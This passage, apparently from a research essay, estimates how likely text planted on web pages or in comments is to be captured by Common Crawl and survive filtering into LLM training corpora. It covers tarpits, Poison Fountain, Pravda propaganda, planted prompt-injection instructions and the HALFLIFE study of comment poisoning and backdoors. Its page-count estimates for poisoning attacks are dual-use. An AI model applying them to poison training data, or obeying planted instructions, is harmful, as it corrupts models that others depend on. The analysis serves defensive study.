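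The counts are more useful for comparing one month with the next. Between May and June 2026, the number of new addresses fell by 28%, while the snapshot shrank by only 3%. Unless the supply of unvisited addresses shrank too, the average new page's chance of being captured fell by more than a quarter, even if the page itself didn't change.

### The pool of candidates

The best public guide to how many addresses a crawl could capture is still Nagel's figure from 2023, when the 3 billion pages of an average crawl linked to over 25 billion different addresses, or about eight per captured page. If 30% of the captures were new, as in recent snapshots, CCBot reached 0.9 billion new addresses from a pool of 25 billion, or just under 4%. At the same ratio, the August 2026 snapshot would have a pool of about 17 billion addresses and again a rate of about 4%.

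This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. CCBot had already visited some of the 25 billion addresses, and if it had visited half of them, the rate for new addresses would be about 7%. Sitemaps add candidates that no captured page links to, which lowers the rate. Much of the pool is also junk, such as the same page under many slightly different addresses, so a page with real text may have a better than average chance of being captured. The pool excludes pages that Common Crawl has not discovered.

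Older figures suggest that getting into the CrawlDb may be harder than getting from there into a snapshot. Nagel wrote in 2018, in *how complete is CommonCrawl?* (Portabella, 2016), that Common Crawl was updating the database each month with 3 to 4 billion addresses from links, sitemaps and donations, of which only 500 million to 1 billion were new to it. Snapshots in 2025 and 2026 captured new addresses at about that rate. If new addresses were still entering the database at the 2018 rate, the crawler would eventually visit most of them. But by 2023 Common Crawl was feeding in over twice as many addresses in total, and the number of new ones has probably grown too.

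### Losses after selection

CCBot fetched 3 billion of the 4 billion addresses on the 2023 fetch list and got pages from 45 million of the 60 million hosts, or 75% in both cases.

These losses are uneven. If each address had an independent one-in-four chance of failing, a host with five listed addresses would lose all five only about once in a thousand times. Failures on this scale must fall largely on hosts with only one or two listed addresses, or on hosts where every address fails together because the server is down or robots.txt blocks CCBot. The lock site has a working server and allows every crawler, so once its page is on the fetch list, its chance of being captured should be better than 75%.

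An experiment in July 2026 shows more directly what happens to an address once Common Crawl has it. Common Crawl wanted to know how many sites publish an llms.txt file, which describes the site to language models. Its *What is actually inside llms.txt* reports that the project added about 7.0 million possible addresses for such files to the crawl's seed list. Most were on hosts chosen at random from those CCBot had recently fetched successfully.

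CCBot requested 6.56 million llms.txt addresses in that crawl, which is 94% of the number seeded. Most of the files did not exist. About 20% of the requests got a successful response, but only 9% got a text file of the expected kind. Servers responded to 3% of requests with errors other than "not found". A few of the 6.56 million addresses may have come from ordinary links, so 94% could be slightly too high. The seeds may also have received special priority, but Common Crawl does not discuss this.

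The experiment skipped discovery and used hosts already in good standing. Under those conditions, CCBot is nearly certain to request an address it has never visited. The lock page's chance is somewhere between that and the 4% for the whole pool. A link from a site that Common Crawl samples heavily would raise it, but the published counts can't show by how much.

### Repeat visits and added text

For text added to an existing page, the important number is how often CCBot returns. In 2016 Nagel told Portabella that the July and August crawls that year had together fetched 1.95 billion different addresses, and that 1.25 billion of these were in both crawls. The Jaccard similarity, a standard measure of overlap that divides the number of shared addresses by the total, was about 0.65.

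CCBot returned to a larger share of addresses than the Jaccard similarity of 0.65 suggests. If the July and August crawls were the same size, each contained 1.6 billion addresses, and 1.25 billion of July's, or 78%, appeared again in August. Nagel thought this was too much repetition and wanted the crawls to be more diverse.

The snapshots have since become more diverse, as the counts of new addresses show. According to Common Crawl, the August 2026 snapshot contains 2.14 billion pages, including 0.7 billion at new addresses. CCBot could have visited the other 1.44 billion in July. The July snapshot also contained 2.14 billion pages, so CCBot returned to at most 67% of them in August. The real figure is probably well below that, because many of the 1.44 billion may have last appeared in a snapshot from years earlier.

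Suppose someone posts a comment about the lock under an article that was in last month's snapshot. Assume that CCBot's chance of returning this month is at the ceiling of 67%, and that if it returns, it visits once, at a random time in a 30-day cycle. If a moderator deletes the comment after three days, the chance of capture is 0.67 × 3/30, or about 7%. If the comment stays up all month, the chance is 67%. CCBot favours pages that change often, so an article with an active comment section may get more visits than the average page, and one with a quiet section may get fewer.

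When CCBot does return to a page, it nearly always stores something different. Common Crawl also measures the overlap in content between snapshots by comparing digests, short fingerprints that change if any part of the stored response changes. In its comparisons up to late 2024, the overlap was about as small as the 1% error in the estimates. A new comment would change the digest, but so would a different advertisement or an updated date at the top of the page, so we can't infer from the low overlap how often the main text or the comments had changed.

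### The chance of capture over several crawls

The lock page does not have to get into any particular snapshot. A corpus like FineWeb draws on dozens of them, so one capture may be enough. If CCBot captures the page in each crawl with probability p, it misses it with probability 1 − p. If the crawls are independent, it misses the page n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, so

P(at least one capture in n crawls) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

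If each monthly crawl independently has a 4% chance of capturing a page, the chance that at least one of twelve crawls captures it is 1 − 0.96^12, or 39%. Reaching 90% takes 57 crawls, or nearly five years. If the chance per crawl is 10%, twelve crawls give 72%, and passing 90% takes 22 crawls. On this reasoning, even a low capture rate would do little to stop someone willing to keep a planted page online for years.

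The formula also assumes that the page stays online. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (Paris, Paris and Baumann, 2026) examined 15 crawls of German university sites and found that about 27% of addresses disappeared each year. If the lock page faced the same risk, its chance of being captured at least once over twelve crawls at 4% each would drop from 39% to 34%, and would never exceed 62% however many crawls followed. The maker can avoid this by continuing to pay for hosting. Someone who plants text on other people's pages can't keep it online this way, and moderators usually delete comments much faster than universities delete web pages.

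A bigger problem is independence. Paris, Paris and Baumann estimated coverage from the overlap between crawls. If a crawl takes a random fraction c of the available addresses, and a fraction α of addresses survives from one year to the next, then the share of one crawl that reappears t years later should be

overlap = c × α^t

On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line, and extending it back to t = 0 gives c. For the German sites, c was 46%. They also defined a bias ratio, the actual overlap divided by the overlap that random sampling would produce. A ratio above 1 means the crawler keeps going back to the same parts of the web.

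Nagel's figures from 2016 allow a rough version of this calculation for Common Crawl. The CrawlDb then held more than 7 billion addresses, and each crawl fetched about 1.6 billion. If each crawl had drawn addresses at random, each address would have had about a 23% chance of being fetched, so about 23% of July's addresses would have reappeared in August. In fact 78% did, which makes the bias ratio about 3.4. Some of the 7 billion addresses were presumably dead, so the true ratio may be lower, but most of them would have to have been dead for it to fall to 1. Common Crawl chose its addresses differently then, and its crawls now overlap less.

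The same bias shows up in the crawls of 2020 to 2025, which is why Paris and colleagues gave their model a persistent core of domains. They counted how many domains from one crawl reappeared in later ones, and how many different domains a run of crawls accumulated. If every domain had the same chance of capture, a single pair of values for coverage and survival would fit both counts, but it didn't. Domains that come back every time dominate the first count, and newcomers dominate the second. The two counts agreed much better once the model included the core.

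A made-up set of 1,000 pages, of which each crawl captures 100 on average, shows how a core affects the formula.

| | Chance per crawl | Pages captured at least once in 12 crawls |
|---|---|---|
| All pages equal | 10% for every page | 718 |
| With a core | 100% for 80 pages, about 2.2% for the other 920 | 293 |

Every snapshot is the same size in both cases, and the average chance of capture is 10%. But with a core, most of each crawl goes to the same 80 pages. For a fixed average chance, unequal chances always reduce the expected number of pages captured at least once, because the extra captures of the favoured pages are repeats. A new page starts outside the core, so its chance of being captured at least once in the twelve crawls is 23%, compared with 72% when all pages have equal chances.

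A page that one crawl misses is also less likely to be captured by the next, which the formula doesn't account for. Someone who doesn't know which group a page belongs to would give it a 10% chance of capture in the first crawl. If CCBot misses the page, it cannot be in the core, and its chance in the next crawl is only 2.2%. A planter whose page has been absent from six snapshots should expect it to be absent from the seventh, unless something changes, such as a new link from a well-connected site.

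In practice, pages outside the core do get some new chances. Common Crawl samples links again each month, so an address left out in March may be captured in April. Nothing that happens after the first capture affects the formula, because the text is already in the archive.

### What a single site can show

The simple formula can be badly wrong, as it is for Mohanadasan's website, which was used to try out the automated audit. By Mohanadasan's count, the July 2026 snapshot had 42 of the 97 pages in the site's sitemap, or 43%. If each page had a 43% chance of being captured in every crawl, the chance of missing all of the last twelve crawls would be about one in a thousand, and most pages would have been captured about five times. But one article was captured only once, in July 2026.

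The July rate did not apply to the whole year, since CCBot took only two pages from the site in August 2025. The article may also be less than a year old, in which case some of the twelve crawls came too early to capture it. One small site is not enough to estimate the typical rate, but it shows that a site's chances of being captured can change a great deal within a year.

A large site can also have a low rate because Common Crawl limits how much it takes from each host and domain. In December 2019, CCBot fetched 128,000 addresses from the website of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In the mailing-list thread *Incomplete crawl of a specific website?*, Nagel said this was about a tenth of the number that Google and Bing reported, and proposed combining several monthly crawls to cover more of the site.

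Common Crawl is testing an index that may soon provide a more direct count. For each host, it gives the number of pages that Common Crawl has fetched and still considers too fresh to fetch again. For Common Crawl's own site, this number is much larger than the number of pages fetched in any one crawl.

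## Planted and generated pages found in Common Crawl

Common Crawl's index is public, so anyone who knows a planted page's address can check whether CCBot captured it and download the stored copy. Researchers have done this for pages from tools that people deploy against AI crawlers and from several propaganda networks. Others have searched the archive's text for planted material without knowing where it was. Both methods have found captured pages, but they can find only pages that are in the archive, and those they find are usually already notorious.

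### Tools that trap or mislead crawlers

Zhang and colleagues tracked the output of three tools that opponents of generative AI discuss on Reddit. Nepenthes, released in January 2025, is a tarpit, a tool that serves crawlers an endless maze of generated pages. It generates the text with a Markov chain, which picks each word based on what usually follows the previous words in a sample text, so the phrases sound normal but the sentences make no sense. Iocaine, another tarpit, serves pages that contain little besides titles and links.

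Poison Fountain is a web service that generates code and prose with deliberate errors, and site owners can forward crawlers' requests to it. About a week after the launch, Landymore (2026) reported in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that its makers said they wanted "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Of the three, only Poison Fountain is meant to poison data, since the tarpits mainly waste a crawler's time.

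The researchers collected 173 candidate addresses from Reddit posts and comments and kept eight public endpoints that people had disclosed as serving generated content. They looked these up in the six crawls from January to June 2026 and checked every stored page, because a domain can be in the index without any of its generated content. Three of the eight had generated content in the archive.

| Endpoint | Captures | Distinct documents |
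|---|---|---|
| Nepenthes maze | 511 | 495 |
| A blogger's self-built tarpit | 179 | 55 |
| Poison Fountain feed | 14 | 14 |
| Five other endpoints | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 704 | 564 |

The other five each failed for a different reason. One site blocked AI crawlers. Another assembled its text in the visitor's browser using JavaScript, which CCBot doesn't run, so CCBot stored the pages without the text. One server returned only "too many requests" errors to CCBot, and one supposed trap served ordinary blog posts. The last was a Poison Fountain deployment that someone had set up independently of the developer, and Common Crawl had no record of it.

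Of these cases, that independent deployment is the most similar to the lock page. The three endpoints that did appear in Common Crawl all belonged to people who had built the tools, and press coverage of Nepenthes and Poison Fountain probably gave crawlers more links to follow.

Even the maze, which could have supplied any number of pages, averaged only 85 captures per crawl. The domain budget probably did not cause this low number, because 85 is far below the lowest limits that Nagel gave for 2022. Link sampling and low page scores are more likely causes, since few outside sites would link to pages deep inside a maze.

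The blogger's tarpit reuses a small pool of pages under many addresses, so its 179 captures contained only 55 distinct documents. One page appeared under 13 addresses. Nepenthes generates separate text for each address, and Poison Fountain generates a new response for every request.

The total of 564 depends heavily on which sites the researchers counted. They excluded two sites run by Iocaine's developer because nobody in their Reddit data had disclosed them. Those two sites had 4,353 distinct generated documents, nearly eight times as many as all the other endpoints together. Including them would raise the total to 4,917.

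A site with many captured pages may still contribute few documents to a corpus. The researchers ran the stored pages through a copy of FineWeb's filters, which kept 3.0% of the Nepenthes pages and 69.1% of those from the blogger's tarpit. At those rates, a corpus built from the same six crawls would include about 15 documents from Nepenthes and 38 from the blogger's tarpit, although Nepenthes had nine times as many stored pages. Iocaine would contribute almost nothing, because FineWeb's text extractor found no main text in 1,999 of the 2,000 Iocaine pages that the researchers generated themselves.

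Poison Fountain's 14 documents are a minimum, because when other site owners pass crawlers to the feed, its output appears at their addresses, and outsiders don't know which addresses to check. Searching the archive for the output's text doesn't work either, because the service never seems to repeat an error. Human annotators confirmed hundreds of errors in a sample of its responses, and each appeared only once in the 2,000 responses collected. The phrases that did recur, such as licence notices, were genuine and also appear in ordinary code.

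Some of the 14 may also be harmless. The annotators found an error in only 68% of the 322 responses they examined, so four or five of the archived documents probably contain no errors. The total of 564 doesn't show that the tools have passed the threshold of 250 documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. Those 250 were all used to train a model to give the same response to the same trigger, whereas the captured documents have no trigger in common and are mostly random prose.

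### One page in FineWeb

FineWeb, as released, draws on crawls up to June 2025, before any of the captures in the table. But CCBot had already discovered the Nepenthes maze by then, and it captured 53 of the maze's pages in four crawls that year. Zhang and colleagues searched the more than 443 million FineWeb documents that come from two of those crawls. Those two crawls contained 36 maze pages, one of which was in FineWeb.

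The page contains the words "was largely outside of the population of Las Vegas" in a sentence that is otherwise about baseball and the Dutch. FineWeb's language filter gave the page a 98.5% score for English. The page's timestamp in FineWeb matches the Common Crawl capture to the second, so the text came from that capture and not from a copy elsewhere.

One page in 36 is 2.8%, close to the 3.0% that survived the researchers' own copy of the filters, but the match is only weak evidence because the sample is so small. If the true survival rate were 3.0%, the researchers would still have had a one-in-three chance of finding no pages, and one success in 36 is compatible with any rate from about 0.1% to 14%.

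Within months of the tool's release, Common Crawl had archived a generated page from the developer's server. The page later passed the filters for a corpus that anyone can train on. A single page of gibberish won't hurt a model, but this one shows that generated pages can reach training data, and that the process can be quick.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of Russian websites that republish posts from state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels, operates on a much larger scale. The French agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024. *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (Nelly P., 2026) reports that CheckFirst, a company that investigates disinformation, had collected 15.0 million of the network's articles from 88 sites in 47 languages by late October 2026.

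The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, considers the network "almost certainly intended" to influence language models. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026) reports that the archive held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

That is a thousandfold increase, but over the same period the site's listing grew by many more articles than CCBot captured. By October 2026 the English site had published 2.4 million articles. If its output rose and fell with the rest of the network's, it had published 1.4 or 1.5 million by November 2025, which gives a rough capture rate of just under 3%. The true rate may be lower, because DFRLab does not say whether the 40,000 captures include repeat captures of the same article.

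This 3% depends as much on the publisher's output as on the crawler. When a site publishes thousands of articles a week and Common Crawl limits how many it takes, each additional article lowers the percentage. The percentage could be far higher for a site with the same links and a tenth of the output.

DFRLab thinks captures increased in late 2024 because the domain had become more valuable to CCBot, and Nagel's limits support this. Forty thousand articles in a year is about 3,300 per monthly crawl, over three times the 2022 limit for the lowest-ranked domains. If the limits are still similar, the site must have risen well above the bottom rank. DFRLab also credits the site's sitemap, but Common Crawl samples sitemaps mainly from high-ranking domains, so the sitemap probably helped only after the site's rank had improved.

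### A larger count that does not hold up

In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi, who works on training data for language models, reports far more Pravda material in Common Crawl. Brandizzi searched 29.1 billion archived documents for 306 domains compiled from published reports about the network. Matches rose from 3,783 in 2013 to 879,992 in 2020 and 1,966,501 in 2024. Brandizzi concludes that the network has been seeding the web since at least 2013.

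The 879,992 documents from 2020 are very unlikely to have come from the Pravda network. According to CheckFirst's 2025 report *"Pravda" Network*, the network has been targeting Ukrainian and Western audiences since 2022, and the oldest articles in the company's dataset are from June 2023.

Most of Brandizzi's matches from 2024 must also be something other than network articles. By CheckFirst's count, the network had published only about 3 million articles in all languages by the end of that year. If the matches were mainly network articles, CCBot would have captured a large part of everything the network had ever published, yet DFRLab could find only 37 English articles in November 2024.

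The most likely explanation is that the list included real newspapers. "Pravda" means "truth" in several Slavic languages, Slovakia has a national daily called Pravda, and Ukrainska Pravda is one of Ukraine's best-known news sites. Ukrainian and Slovak together made up 68% of the matches. Brandizzi didn't analyse English, so the search doesn't directly test DFRLab's figure. In a note to the article, Brandizzi estimates that only about 2.68% of the matching documents were "hardcore propaganda".

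Brandizzi also searched Nemotron, a corpus that NVIDIA sorted by quality, and found 30 matching documents per million in the high-quality part and 2 per million in the low-quality part. Brandizzi worries that the quality filters miss subtle propaganda. But if most of the matches are ordinary journalism, a good filter would produce the same result.

### Doppelgänger, Glassbridge and RT

Besides counting captures, DFRLab tested whether a model had learned the text. It used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that continues whatever text it receives and has not been trained to act as an assistant. DFRLab entered the opening of a known article and checked whether the model produced the rest.

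| Material | Captures in Common Crawl | Reproduced by the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Pravda, English articles | about 40,000 by November 2025 | too recent to test |
| Doppelgänger's news site | nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | no |
| Glassbridge articles | pages stored without article text | no |
| A press release linked to Glassbridge | yes | almost word for word |
| An RT article on "biolabs" | at least 17 in 2023 | almost word for word |

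Doppelgänger is a long-running Russian influence operation, and the site in the table is its outlet Reliable Russian News (RRN). CCBot seems to have captured a much larger share of RRN than of Pravda. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) lists a research dataset of about 14,000 articles from RRN and a sister site, covering 2022 and 2023. CCBot's 10,000 archived RRN pages are a lot by comparison, even if many of them are repeats or index pages.

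DFRLab nevertheless couldn't get the model to reproduce any RRN text, and concluded that capture alone doesn't guarantee that a model trains on a page. That conclusion is true, but this test is weak evidence for it, because language models mostly memorise passages that appear many times in their training data. If each article appeared only once or twice, Meta could have trained on all 10,000 pages without this method detecting it.

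Glassbridge is Google's name for a group of Chinese public relations firms that pass off state media as independent news. Common Crawl's index lists many of their sites, but the articles load through JavaScript, and DFRLab found no article text in the several stored pages it checked. Counting addresses in the index would therefore overstate how many of these articles Common Crawl captured.

The same sites also carry paid press releases, which don't need JavaScript, so CCBot stored their text. The model completed one of these almost word for word, an announcement by China's state broadcaster CGTN of a documentary about the Iraq War. This shows that the text was in the training data, but it doesn't show that Glassbridge put it there, because CGTN also sent the announcement through PR Newswire, a large distribution service, and Meta could have picked it up from any site that printed it.

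The RT article, from January 2023, repeated a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. RT is a Russian state broadcaster with a huge website, and CCBot can find its articles without anyone planting them. Li and colleagues counted 8.26 million English pages from Russian state outlets in FineWeb, including repeat captures of the same page, more than from any country except the United States.

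### Is training data already compromised?

Based on these results, DFRLab writes that training data "has already been compromised", but its caveats greatly weaken that claim. The lab says that a page's presence in Common Crawl doesn't mean any particular model trained on it, that Meta filters its data, and that nobody can reconstruct a model's training data precisely from its completions. The model it tested was about two generations old, and its December 2023 cutoff came before the network had written most of its articles.

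None of the covert operations passed both tests. CCBot captured Pravda's articles, but DFRLab could not check whether a model had learned them. It could check the RRN and Glassbridge articles, and Llama reproduced neither. The only two texts Llama reproduced came from openly state-run broadcasters. This is evidence that it learned some state media, which is not surprising given the 8.26 million pages in FineWeb.

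DFRLab also predicts that the Pravda articles "will almost certainly skew" models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. Yet Pravda writes nothing of its own, and its main sources include the state agencies TASS and RIA Novosti. In English, the 40,000 captured articles are equal to about 0.5% of the number of Russian state media pages already in FineWeb, and those pages have survived filtering while the 40,000 have not. DFRLab suggests, but has not tested, that the articles might matter more on a subject that few other sites cover or in a language with little text online.

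Developers can also exclude a known network from their training data. The makers of TildeOpen, a multilingual model, did this with the Pravda network's domains, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). They believed nobody had filtered out Russian state propaganda this way before, so other developers may well have left the network's articles in.

DFRLab found that one propaganda network grew from almost no pages in Common Crawl to tens of thousands within a year. Any developer who trains on recent snapshots without checking domains could include these pages. It is still unknown whether training on them changes a model's answers.

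### Searching the archive by its text

Looking up addresses only works for sites that someone has already exposed. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) instead searched the text of pages for planted instructions, which tell any AI system that reads the page to drop its task and do something else. They scanned the pages at 1.2 billion addresses, about half of the October 2025 snapshot, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of such instructions.

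The search produced 27,860 matches, but more than half were false alarms, such as tutorials about this kind of attack. The researchers confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000, on only 285 hosts. Most of the instructions are aimed at programs that read pages live, and many are meant to keep scrapers away. Not all of the pages are therefore planted in the strict sense, but CCBot captures them the same way as those that are.

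Site operators had placed 81% of the instructions. Visitors had added 220, in places such as forum and blog comments, on 127 pages across 81 hosts. These directly confirm that text added to someone else's page can reach the archive. Such pages are very rare, about one in 9 million, but nobody knows how many similar comments moderators deleted before CCBot crawled the pages.

About 45% of the instructions could never become training text because they were in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends along with a page. Common Crawl stores these headers, but corpus builders extract text from the page itself.

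Khodayari and colleagues also checked older copies of the pages in the Internet Archive. Where a copy existed, 93% of pages already had a planted instruction three months before the October crawl, and 66% had one a year before. They take this as a sign that planted instructions last a long time. The high percentages are partly a product of the method, because a single crawl is far more likely to capture text that stays online longer. If people posted equal numbers of comments that last a year and comments that a moderator deletes after three days, a crawl would find about 120 of the year-long comments for every one of the others.

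Google ran a similar search over several snapshots and reported in April 2026 that malicious instructions had increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The February snapshot was 8% smaller than November's, so a larger archive can't explain the increase. But Google didn't publish the counts, so the increase could be only a handful of pages. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* also found malicious instructions in a few of the 584,107 files it examined.

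Machine-generated text is now common in the archive. He and Govindan (2026) estimate in *DeGenTWeb* that 20.9% of the sites CCBot captured between January and July 2026 consist mostly of text from language models, up from 2.0% in late 2022. They classified each site as a whole by running a detector on 15 of its pages, and this method wrongly flagged only 0.12% of sites written by people. The detector misses text from the newest models, so the real share is probably higher. The estimate covers only sites with at least 15 substantial pages of English prose, which excludes most of the sites they sampled.

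This fits Nagel's account of how Common Crawl selects addresses, since nothing in it depends on who or what wrote the text. If the lock maker has a chatbot write all ten pages of the site, that alone shouldn't make them less likely to be captured.

### Why found cases give no capture rate

Three of the eight endpoints were successful, but that 38% is not a reliable estimate of the capture rate. Even if the eight were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 76%. They are not a random sample, because people had disclosed them on Reddit, in some cases to recruit other site owners, and each disclosure put another link or mention on the web. The lock maker wants to avoid publicity, because a developer who hears about a planted page can remove it.

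The rate would also apply to endpoints, while someone planting pages needs a rate per page, which can't be calculated for an endless maze. When Zhang and colleagues ran their own crawler through a local copy of Iocaine, it found an average of 4.37 new addresses per request. After 1,500 requests it still had over 5,000 addresses to visit, and it would never have finished. The 511 captures from the Nepenthes maze are a tiny fraction of the pages it could have served, but that doesn't mean a page with one fixed address has almost no chance of being captured.

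Most failed attempts to plant pages in Common Crawl go unnoticed. If a thousand people each put up a small site like the lock maker's and CCBot captures ten, a researcher searching the archive can find only those ten. The makers of the other 990 have no reason to announce them. We know about the failed Poison Fountain deployment only because someone had mentioned it online.

A search can avoid this problem by starting from a complete list made before anyone knows which entries are in the archive. One study of Chinese censorship came close to doing this. According to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for getting around internet censorship, the researchers searched Common Crawl for 326 Chinese government and state media domains and found content from 325. These are established official sites, though, and the study counted a domain as present even if CCBot had captured very little of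 it. By that standard, the English-language Pravda site was already in Common Crawl in November 2024, with 37 articles.

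## Simulated comments on pages already in Common Crawl

Graf and colleagues avoided the problem of unseen failures by simulating the planting. They took pages that Common Crawl had already stored, added poisoned comments to their own copies, and measured how many survived the processing that turns stored pages into training text. Their analysis, HALFLIFE, gives a 0.13% chance of inclusion per page. That figure covers the processing well but does not account for the crawling.

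### How the estimate works

HALFLIFE multiplies three probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it:

P(inclusion) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

For the first factor, Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from the December 2025 snapshot for signs of a comment system, such as the one built into the publishing software WordPress. They found one on 3.4% of the pages, or about 6,200.

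For the second, they replaced existing comments on such pages with questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, then ran the pages through Resiliparse, the tool that extracted the text for Dolma 3 and DCLM. The planted text survived extraction in 71.9% of cases. They also posted comments to private copies of WordPress and confirmed that a comment submitted in the normal way appears in both the page's HTML and the extracted text.

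The third factor comes from the filters used for Dolma 3. Rules of thumb about things like length and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages. The English filter kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of what was left. Together that makes 5.5%. Removing duplicates made no difference. The whole calculation is then

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The paper's introduction gives 0.15% instead and doesn't explain the difference, which is too small to matter here.

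Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents for their simplest backdoor. At an inclusion probability of 0.0013, a planter would have to comment on about 190,000 pages (250 / 0.0013) to get that many into a corpus. Graf and colleagues allow for a lower inclusion probability and put the number of pages between 100,000 and a million, which they consider feasible with automated commenting.

The paper also compares its 0.13% with Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. But the 0.13% assumes that a planter has commented on every page that has comments, which would be about 73 million pages in the December 2025 snapshot. The comparison shows how much of the web is open to this kind of planting, not how much any one planter could reach.

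### What the filters remove

The filters accept or reject whole pages, so whether a comment is kept depends mostly on the article above it. Of the pages with their original comments, 7.2% passed the filters, compared with 5.5% of those with planted comments. Graf and colleagues treat this difference as insignificant, although it is a drop of about a quarter.

Rewriting the planted comments did not significantly raise their survival rate either. The researchers had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, revise the comments over several rounds, with feedback on which earlier versions had survived. This result makes sense if survival depends on the page a comment is on. For example, a filter that keeps only English pages will remove a Danish article along with any comment under it, however well the comment is worded.

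The 5.5% applies to one set of filters, as the paper acknowledges. Zhang and colleagues ran 1,904 unfiltered Common Crawl responses through their copies of three other pipelines, and the survival rates varied greatly. The table replaces the 5.5% in the HALFLIFE calculation with each of these rates and leaves the other two factors unchanged.

| Filters | Pages that survive | P(inclusion) | Pages needed for 250 documents |
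|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | 5.5% | 0.13% | 190,000 |
| FineWeb | 8.7% | 0.21% | 120,000 |
| C4 | 15.3% | 0.37% | 67,000 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.2% | 0.005% | 5 million |

This substitution is rough because Zhang and colleagues sampled pages with and without comments, and each pipeline extracts text differently. The DCLM rate is also based on about four surviving pages. Still, the choice of filters could plausibly raise or lower the answer by a factor of ten or more between corpora, so a planter who doesn't know which corpus a developer will use can't know the odds.

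### Pages considered and comments posted

The 190,000 figure is the number of pages in the sample, not the number of comments, and 96.6% of those pages have no comment system. Only about 6,300 of 190,000 typical pages would have comments.

Leaving out the first factor gives the same number. A comment already on a stored page has a 4% chance (0.719 × 0.055) of reaching the corpus, so getting 250 into the corpus would take about 6,300 comments (250 / 0.04). A planter who looks only for pages with comments therefore has far less work than the headline figure implies.

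An appendix to the paper breaks down the comment systems by type, and only 84,429 of its 372,883 pages, or 23%, let people post without an account. If the planter can use only those, the first factor falls from 3.4% to about 0.8%, and the number of pages to consider rises to more than 800,000. The true share may be even lower because, as Graf and colleagues point out, a site's defences against bots don't show up in its stored HTML.

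The appendix and the main text give page counts that can't both describe the same scan. The appendix reports 372,883 pages with comments in 100 of the snapshot's archive files, but the main text reports scanning only 181,857 pages in total, from 200 files. The 3.4% and every total that depends on it are therefore provisional. The 4% per comment doesn't depend on the 3.4%.

### The missing return visit

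In Graf and colleagues' second factor, P(captured | injectable), "captured" means that the comment survived text extraction. They did not measure whether a crawler would fetch and store a page, and they could not have done so with this sample, because CCBot had already fetched and stored every page in it.

On the live web, CCBot would also have to return to the page before a moderator deletes the comment. In the simulation, every comment is captured because the researchers put it directly into the stored copy.

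Let r be the probability that CCBot fetches the page at least once between the posting and the deletion of the comment. The full calculation is then

P(inclusion) = 0.034 × r × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013 × r

Nobody has measured r for comments. If it were 0.1, for illustration, the chance of inclusion would drop to 0.013%, and 250 documents would require about 1.9 million pages, or 63,000 comments. That is already outside the range that Graf and colleagues give.

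The real value could be higher or lower, and it must vary widely between sites. A comment on an abandoned, unmoderated blog may stay up for years, so r approaches 1 if CCBot still visits, while a moderator on a busy news site may delete a comment within the hour. Revisit rates for pages in general limit r for any single crawl, but they don't account for moderation. The 0.13% is best read as the value for comments that stay up until the crawler returns, and as an upper limit for all others.

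### Whether 250 comments would be enough

The target of 250 comes from a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish. Comments are better suited to making a model favour one product over another, which is closer to the lock maker's aim. Graf and colleagues tested this too. They trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that included a small amount of planted text favouring, for example, Boeing over Airbus. They then checked which of two otherwise identical answers had the higher probability under each model.

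When planted text made up 0.001% of the training tokens, the largest model chose the promoted company 63.7% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a model trained on clean text. After further training on ordinary instructions and conversations, the advantage shrank to 2.3 percentage points.

For a model of this size, which trained on about 52 billion tokens, that 0.001% is 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of the length used in the simulation. At a 4% survival rate, someone would have to post about 250,000 comments to get that many into the corpus, even if CCBot returned in time for every one. The experiment didn't measure the smallest number that works, so fewer might be enough, but the result gives no reason to think that 250 comments would get the lock recommended.

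Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. When Graf and colleagues simulated this, claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents, but runs of random characters in only 1.2%. The gibberish backdoor behind the figure of 250 would therefore be among the attacks most likely to be removed.

### Why advertisements fail

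The same analysis also rules out planting text through automated advertising networks, which let anyone buy space on other people's pages. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages from the same snapshot and found no text advertisements, because CCBot doesn't run the scripts that load them. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders for a script to fill, and most of the rest were impossible to classify.

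A crawler that runs scripts would do little better. The researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages in an automated browser, and 76% of the ad slots filled with a frame from another site, whose contents don't become part of the page's own text. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but none of the text they inspected came from an advertiser. It was either Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray code. The second factor is therefore effectively zero here, and spending more on advertising wouldn't change that.

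### Proposed defences

Each factor in the calculation is also a place to intervene. Site owners can lower the first factor by requiring people to log in, limiting how fast they can post, and moderating comments. In the appendix, WordPress runs on 85% of the pages with comments, so improving its default settings could have a large effect.

Corpus builders can lower the second by removing comments during extraction, or by filtering them separately from the article. This is probably the strongest of the proposals, because it works whether or not a moderator catches the comment in time. But it could also remove useful text, since visitors write much of what is useful on the web, such as answers in help forums. Graf and colleagues also suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing snapshots to flag pages where new comments have appeared. The comparison needs an earlier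 copy of the page, so it wouldn't help with a new site like the lock maker's.

### Expired domains and Wikipedia

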